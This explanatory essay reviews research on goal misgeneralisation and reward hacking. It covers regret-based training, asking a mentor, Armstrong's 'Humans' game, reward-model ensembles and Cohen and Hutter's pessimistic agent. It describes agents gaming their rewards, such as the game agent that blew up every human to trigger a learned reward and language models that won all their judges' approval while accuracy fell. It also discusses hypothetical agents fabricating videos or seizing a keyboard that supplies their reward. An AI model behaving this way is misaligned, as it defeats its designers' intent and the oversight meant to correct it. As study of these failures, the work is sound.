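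Suppose reaching the cheese is worth 1, and the cheese is in the corner in all but one of every 1,000 training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner scores 0.999 on average. Ordinary training stops when the average score is good enough. If any score within 0.01 of the best possible is good enough, training may produce this mouse, which will score 0 if the cheese is never in the corner in later mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the share of training mazes that distinguish the cheese from the corner is no larger than the allowed shortfall from the best possible score.

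Their alternative uses regret, which is how far a policy π falls short of the best possible policy in a given maze θ:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

V is the expected reward under the true goal. An adversary chooses the mix of mazes in which the mouse's average regret is highest, and the mouse trains to minimize that regret. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 in the odd maze and 0 in the other 999, so the adversary keeps showing it the odd one. A mouse whose worst-case regret is at most 0.01 comes within 0.01 of the best possible score in any mix of these mazes, including any it meets after training. The adversary doesn't need to know that corners are the proxy. If the adversary is imperfect, the guarantee weakens in proportion.

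The adversary has to look for high regret rather than low scores. If a maze has its cheese walled off, every mouse scores 0, and an adversary looking for low scores could keep choosing that maze although the mouse would learn nothing from it. The mouse's regret there is also 0, because no policy could have done better.

In experiments on grid-world mazes, standard training with randomly drawn mazes led to goal misgeneralisation. Existing methods that search for high-regret mazes were more robust, and the more advanced ones failed less often, but these methods did not always find the policy the theory calls for.

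Abdel Sadek and colleagues state the assumption that matters most for R1 and R2: the reward stays reliable in situations that distinguish between candidate rewards. If the reward came from people watching a screen, the method could make matters worse. In the earlier budget example, an agent with 100 units of money could make 10 people happy or fabricate 1,000 videos. If the agent pursued R1 and filmed the 10 people, viewers would count 10 happy people where they could have counted 1,000, so its measured regret would be 990. The adversary would seek out such situations, and training would push the agent from R1 to R2.

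Simulated worlds avoid this problem, because designers can read from the program whether a simulated person is happy and base the reward on that. The agent would still have to generalize the goal from simulated people to real ones.

The agent would also need to perceive the difference. If an agent sees only pixels and earns 1 for correctly saying whether a clip is real, an adversary can show it either a real clip or a perfect fabrication. An agent that says "real" with probability q has a regret of 1 − q for the real clip and q for the fabrication, so its worst-case regret is at least one half. For agents with a limited view, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee that allows for the regret no policy could avoid, which in this case is half the maximum reward.

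### Asking a mentor

The adversary can only choose among situations that the designers can create before releasing the agent. If none of those distinguishes the intended goal from the proxy, the agent will need help after release. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh et al., 2024), in which an agent in an unfamiliar situation can ask an expert what to do, with a penalty for each request.

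Trinh and colleagues tested several rules for when an agent should ask a mentor for help, using CoinRun agents that had trained with the coin at the end of the level. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but the rules that relied on the agent's internal state tended to call the mentor only after the agent had already made a mistake. They then found signs that the agent did not represent the coin internally at all. During training it could succeed by going right, so it had no need to keep track of the coin, and it did not register a coin in a new place as unfamiliar.

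This is a problem for the simple monitor that Byrnes and Armstrong both want. An agent that learned from D0 to attend only to what is on the screen might not detect anything unusual in a world full of fabricated videos.

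## Does hedging protect what people value?

An agent that gets no usable answers from people can still hedge between its candidate rewards. The most direct test of this is "Humans", a small game Armstrong built in 2026. Its agents learn from pictures of the screen, and nobody tells them which features matter.

### The frowny face

In the game, humans enter from the left, and the player has to get them past obstacles and off the right side of the screen before they die. One key makes the leading human drill through the obstacle in front. Another makes that human explode, which clears some obstacles but kills anybody nearby. Each rescue lengthens a yellow score bar at the top of the screen. After an explosion, a large yellow frowny face appears to remind human players that they have made a mistake.

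The intended reward is the number of humans saved, and repeatedly pressing the drill key is almost optimal. Armstrong recorded a person playing well, labelled each rescue as a reward, and trained a model to recognise rescues from the ten frames before and after them. The model was almost perfect on recordings it had not seen, but it had mostly learned to recognise the growing bar. In altered images, a growing bar without a rescue triggered the learned reward more often than a rescue without a growing bar.

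The frowny face, meant as a warning to human players, covered the score bar in yellow, and the model rated this more highly than a real rescue. An agent trained on the learned reward therefore pressed the explosion key as often as it could and blew up all the humans.

Armstrong then looked for a way to detect the error without human help. He collected images of high-scoring moments from the recordings and from the exploding agent, and split each set into levels 0 to 9 and levels 10 to 19, with about 400 images in each of the four groups. A classifier learned to tell the agent's images from the recordings in its first pass through the data, but took longer to tell the two ranges of levels apart. The agent's behaviour therefore differed more from the recordings than the two ranges of levels differed from each other.

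Such a difference is only a warning sign, because the agent might have found a clever new way to save people. Armstrong points out that the agent could then show both sets of images to a person and ask whether both deserve a reward. He wanted to see how far the agent could get without asking, so he trained a second reward model on the same recordings, adding the exploding agent's high-scoring moments as examples of low reward. An agent that maximised this corrected reward pressed the drill key constantly, and the classifier could not easily tell this agent's high-scoring moments from the recordings.

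This check works because explosions look unlike anything in the recordings, so it would miss a perfect fabrication.

### Five mixtures

The agent now had two candidates, the faulty reward and the corrected one. Armstrong compared five ways of combining them. Two used the worst case, one at each moment and the other over a whole game. The other three were weighted sums, normalised by what the best policy for each reward would earn.

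| What the agent maximised | Result |
|---|---|
| Faulty reward alone | Blew up all the humans |
| Corrected reward alone | Saved almost everybody |
| Worst case at each moment | Saved almost everybody |
| Worst case over a whole game | Saved almost everybody |
| Normalised sum, corrected reward counted double | Almost as good |
| Normalised sum, equal weights | In between, with unstable training |
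| Normalised sum, faulty reward counted double | Disastrous |

Simple arithmetic could produce this order. Suppose, using invented numbers, that exploding everybody earns the maximum under the faulty reward and nothing under the corrected one, while drilling earns the maximum under the corrected reward and 20% of the maximum under the faulty one. With equal weights, drilling scores 0.6 and exploding 0.5, a narrow margin for a training process that varies from run to run. If the faulty reward counts double, exploding wins by 0.67 to 0.47. If the corrected reward counts double, drilling wins by 0.73 to 0.33. Under the worst-case rule, which uses no weights, drilling scores 0.2 and exploding 0.

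The result agrees with the earlier budget example, in which normalisation alone did not make the agent hedge. But it is weak evidence that hedging is useful. A mixture is supposed to help when the agent cannot tell which candidate is right, and here the corrected reward did just as well on its own. If explosions had been a legitimate way to save people that the human player had overlooked, the worst-case agents would have ignored it.

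### What the corrected reward had learned

A reader copied Armstrong's code and examined what the two reward models responded to. The reader altered some images so that the bar grew although nobody had been saved, and others so that somebody was saved but the bar stayed frozen. The response to the bar alone was 0.578 under the faulty reward and 0.597 under the corrected one. The response to a rescue with a frozen bar stayed near 0 under both. This pattern held for every number of negative examples the reader tried, from none to Armstrong's original 720.

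The correction had changed the agent's behaviour but not the concept behind it. Both models apparently still treated the growing bar as necessary and sufficient for a reward, and the corrected one had only stopped rewarding frowny faces. The reader's explanation was that the negative examples came from ordinary play, in which the bar grows whenever someone is saved. Such examples can remove a hack, but they cannot teach the model to value the rescue rather than the growing bar.

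Positive examples worked better. The reader redrew frames of real rescues so that the bar stayed frozen, and labelled them as rewards. As few as 40 such frames raised the response to a rescue with a frozen bar above zero. They also lowered the response to the bar alone from 0.516 to 0.191, although nobody had labelled images of the bar alone as negative. The reader measured both responses on levels the models had not trained on.

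This is one reader's informal experiment, but it changes what Armstrong's result means. Neither candidate reward was "save people". The worst-case agents saved people because, in this game, the bar grows only when somebody is saved or when something yellow covers it, and the correction had dealt with the frowny face. If a later version of the game contained another yellow object that looked more like a growing bar, both candidates might reward it, in which case every mixture of them would too.

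The frozen-bar frames correspond to the happy human with no camera nearby, the situation that D0 cannot contain. Someone who already knew the difference between a rescue and a growing bar had to make them. It is encouraging that there are only 40 frames, but they are human feedback about a situation that distinguishes the candidate rewards, and the mixture was supposed to replace that kind of feedback.

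### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models use a related form of hedging. If they train a language model too hard against a single reward model, the score keeps rising while the quality of the answers falls, a problem researchers call overoptimisation. To reduce it, developers can train an ensemble of reward models and combine their scores.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran one of the first systematic tests in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on its choices. Each model in an ensemble had a different random seed, which determines some of the starting parameters and the order of the data. The researchers then compared three ways of combining the five scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a multiple of the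 variance. In some runs they reversed a quarter of the choices, because human labellers disagree at about that rate.

They first used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers from a language model. They saw no overoptimisation with either cautious rule, but the plain average overoptimised when the labels contained errors. Compared with the average result for a single reward model, all three rules improved final quality, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

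The cautious rules were less successful when Coste and colleagues used the ensembles to train the language model itself. The rules reduced overoptimisation but eliminated it only when training also included a small penalty for moving away from the original model's answers. Eliminating it with a single reward model required a penalty twenty times larger, which noticeably lowered performance.

Taking the lowest score in an ensemble prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one reward model does not overestimate the answer. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined how often this condition fails when the data come from real people. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then turned each into five reward models. The 25 reward models of each size had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data. But two from different pretraining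 runs picked different answers as the best of 16 more than half the time, so here too the data had not settled what to reward.

These differences made ensembles useful. On a summarisation task, summaries picked by a single reward model beat the original model's in 85.3% of cases, as scored by a larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for one whose members did not. Taking the lowest score in the ensemble did worse overall than the other ways of combining scores, and the plain average was usually the best or close to it. Coste and colleagues had found more benefit in cautious ways of combining scores, perhaps because random label errors affect each member differently.

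Taking the lowest score also requires the models' scores to share a zero point. Training a reward model on choices between two answers to the same question determines only the difference between their scores, so adding 10 to every score for that question would fit the choices equally well. If one model's scores were 10 lower than the others', the minimum would always come from that model, and the ensemble would be equivalent to a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevented this by training each model so that its scores for the two answers added up to roughly zero.

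### Errors that every member shares

Even the more varied ensembles failed when all their members made the same mistake. In the data on helpful answers, about 8% of answers were lists, and people rejected lists about as often as they preferred them. After training with the ensemble, about half of the language model's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary with fewer claims contains fewer errors.

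Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well for borderline cases that resemble their training data, but not for cases far outside it. There, the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong way. Ensembles trained on D0 would have this problem, since members that differ only in their random seeds could all learn R2.

A simple calculation separates the two kinds of error. Let each member's error have a shared part with variance s² and an individual part with variance v², and let the individual parts be independent of one another. The average of k members then has an error variance of

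s² + v²/k

Adding members to an ensemble reduces only the variance from individual errors. If s² and v² are both 1, the error variance is 2 for a single model, 1.2 for an ensemble of five, and 1.01 for an ensemble of a hundred.

The members' disagreement also depends only on errors they don't share. If every member overestimates an answer by 5, the gaps between their scores don't change. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore argues that nobody can estimate the shared risk without information from outside the ensemble. It adds that members with different seeds, or even different underlying models, may still make the same errors on the answers that optimisation finds.

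Theory supports averaging learned rewards when their errors differ. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that improvements under a learned reward carry over to the true reward if the two are close on the original model's answers. It also derives how fast averaging an ensemble of learned rewards reduces the error. But the average can come arbitrarily close to the true reward only if the learned rewards have no error in common.

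Using different language models as judges has not removed the problem either. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve school mathematics problems while several other models judged its solutions. Combining their judgements made the reward smoother during training than with a single judge. But in both cases, the reward kept rising with longer training while the share of correct answers fell. The model seemed to have found ways to get high scores from all the judges at once.

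### The pessimistic agent

An ensemble contains only the few reward models that its designers have trained. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent that considers a vast set of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about what the agent will observe and what reward it will receive after any series of actions. In the happy-video example, R1 and R2 would belong to different world-models.

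The agent ranks its world-models by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy π with the best worst case:

max over π of min over ν in M_β of V(π, ν)

M_β is the set of world-models the agent has kept, and V(π, ν) is the expected reward from policy π if world-model ν is true, scaled between 0 and 1.

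Such an agent would avoid trying anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. At each step the agent samples a world-model and a guess about the mentor's policy according to their probabilities, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. The mentor chooses the action if this estimate exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often.

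Their safety theorem concerns any event that has not yet happened and that a sufficiently simple program could recognise. The probability that the agent never causes this event for the first time on its own initiative is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

Here w is the starting probability of the true world-model. The theorem compares this model with a "trap" version, which makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts a reward of zero forever. c is how probable the trap version is relative to the true one.

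In the proof, both models fit everything the agent has seen equally well until the event happens, so no evidence can count against the trap version. If β is close enough to 1, the trap version stays among the models the agent considers, and the worst-case value of causing the event is zero. The agent then does something else or, if every option is worth zero, asks the mentor. The agent does not need to know that the event is bad, and its designers do not need to describe it.

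The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 1% and c is one in a thousand, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be no more than 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.01, or one in ten million. Letting the mentor act first helps, because experience raises the probability of the true world-model. If that probability reached 50% before the agent took over, 1 − β could be fifty times larger.

Cohen and Hutter also discuss a case that closely resembles the happy videos. In one world-model, the reward is whatever a camera records or somebody types on a keyboard, and in another it is how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent could benefit from seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would not try, because seizing the keyboard would earn little reward under the second model. Cohen and Hutter call this an informal argument that makes pessimism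 plausible, and they ask for more rigour before anyone relies on it.

The argument works only if the benign model is probable enough for the agent to keep. In the earlier example with 100 labelled videos, R1 was 14 bits behind R2, which gives it a probability of about 0.006%. A 95% pessimistic agent choosing between these two would drop R1 and pursue R2 without caution. It would keep R1 only if β were above about 99.994%. With 1,000 videos and a gap of 141 bits, no practical value of β would be high enough.

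### What caution costs

The pessimistic agent avoids causing unprecedented events, whether good or bad. If nobody had ever cured a certain disease, the agent would have the same reason to avoid curing it as to avoid causing a new disease, and the mentor would have to take the decisive step. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with high probability, causing an unprecedented event is never useful to the agent by its own pessimistic standard. This removes a reason to seize power, but it also leaves most innovation to the mentor, who doesn't ask for permission and could make a mistake.

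The agent can still improve on its mentor by choosing better among things the mentor already does. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin at every step to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns ½. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter expect that even a 99% pessimistic agent would outperform people on many tasks, because people often miss patterns that their own experience supports with 99% confidence.

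No existing computer could run this agent with a rich set of world-models. The agent is guaranteed to match its mentor only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes. Cohen and Hutter hope for workable approximations. They also mention earlier experiments by Gaskett, in which planning for the absolute worst case did more harm than good.

Ensembles are practical, but five reward models need more memory than one, and each has to score every answer. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor to generate and score 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 questions. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes estimating the uncertainty from a single reward model to avoid the extra memory and computation.

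Ensembles whose members share more of their training take less compute to produce, but they may offer less protection because their members are more likely to share errors. *UMM-RM* (2025), which presents a merged reward model as an alternative, describes earlier work that gave one shared network several small output layers. It cites a comparison in which ensembles with separate small add-on modules resisted reward hacking better. Eisenstein and colleagues likewise got their best results from the option that took the most compute, repeating the pretraining.

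### When much of the budget goes to videos

Even if R1 is among the candidates, an agent that maximises a conservative mixture will, by design, spend resources on things nobody wants. In the earlier budget example, half the money went to videos. With ten distinct candidates of equal weight competing for the same budget, R1 would get only a tenth, whether the agent maximised the sum of logarithms or the lowest normalised reward.

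That share might be enough for a very powerful agent, but it is much less attractive in an ordinary product. Customers would soon stop using a cleaning robot that spent nine-tenths of its time on other interpretations of "clean". In the CoinRun test, the agent that pursued both goals got the coin less often than the one that had learned from a person which goal was right.

Asking a person to choose between the candidate rewards is therefore most useful where hedging loses the most value. Designers can combine the two methods by having the agent follow the mixture until it gets a reliable answer and then put more weight on the chosen candidate. This works only if the actions it takes in the meantime are reversible.

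### When the intended reward is missing

The rerun of "Humans" illustrates a more serious weakness. A mixture protects something people value only if at least one candidate scores badly when people lose it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes reward hacking as making decisions with a misspecified model, one whose assumptions do not match reality. Measuring the uncertainty among the available reward models does not remove an error they all contain.

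One response is to consider more rewards than anyone could list. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) has the agent plan for the worst case over rewards that have an assumed degree of correlation, r, with the proxy. The designers then don't have to describe the intended reward separately, but they do have to judge how closely the proxy correlates with it. In the experiments, r ranged from 0.3 for a traffic task to 0.9 for a glucose task. If the designers overestimate the correlation, the set of rewards may exclude the intended one, and if they underestimate it, the agent guards against many rewards that don't reflect anyone's values.

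The pessimistic agent also needs no list, because it treats every sufficiently simple new event as a possible disaster. But this protection ends once an event has happened before. If the mentor has ever fabricated a video, the theorem no longer rules out the agent fabricating another. The theorem can still cover the event "there are now more than a million fabricated videos", if a simple enough world-model could detect it.

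Armstrong would rather improve the candidates than rely on a fixed list. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026), his plan for research on extending values, divides the task into three parts. The AI must recognise that it is in a new situation that matters for its values, work out which features should guide its decision, and then make a good decision. It repeats this process to criticise and improve the decision, partly with outside feedback.

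This answers the objection in principle, since a later round can add a candidate that was missing at first. "Humans" shows how this process could stop too early. The corrected reward passed the agent's own check because its high-scoring moments looked like the recordings, but it still responded to the score bar. Without the frozen-bar frames, the agent had no evidence that another round was necessary. Someone therefore has to think of situations that ordinary play never produces and include them in the outside feedback.

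### When R1 itself goes to an extreme

Suppose the mixture does contain R1, and R1 counts happy humans. An agent that maximises log(R1) + log(R2) still makes R1 as large as it can with the resources it allots to R1. If creating a new happy human takes 10 units of resources and cheering up an unhappy one takes 30, the agent creates new people and leaves the unhappy ones as they are. If electrodes produce happiness with fewer resources than friendship does, it uses electrodes. R2 doesn't prevent this, because it also gives the full reward for a video of people smiling with electrodes in their heads.

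Hedging can prevent the agent from using electrodes to induce happiness if another candidate reward would be low in that outcome. A reward for people living lives they have chosen would be near zero, so the sum of logarithms would fall sharply. Armstrong's 2019 conditions assume that the list includes such a candidate. But a person or a system still has to produce it, and videos of smiling people contain nothing that distinguishes chosen lives from induced happiness.

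Designers can also use a penalty to limit how far the agent moves from ordinary behaviour, as Coste and colleagues did. Their penalty is a coefficient multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the trained model's choices differ from the original model's. If the original model would take some extreme action once in a billion times, an agent that always takes it has a divergence of ln(10⁹), or about 20.7. The agent then loses only about 0.2 points of reward with a coefficient of 0.01, which was enough for the ensembles, and about 4.1 points with the 0.2 that a single reward model needed.

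Either penalty would stop an extreme action only if the action gained less reward than the penalty subtracted. If R1 gave one point for each happy human, a plan to create a billion of them would easily outweigh both penalties. Eisenstein and colleagues add that such a penalty does not correct errors in the reward, and that designers want the model to move away from its original behaviour when they are confident that the change is an improvement.
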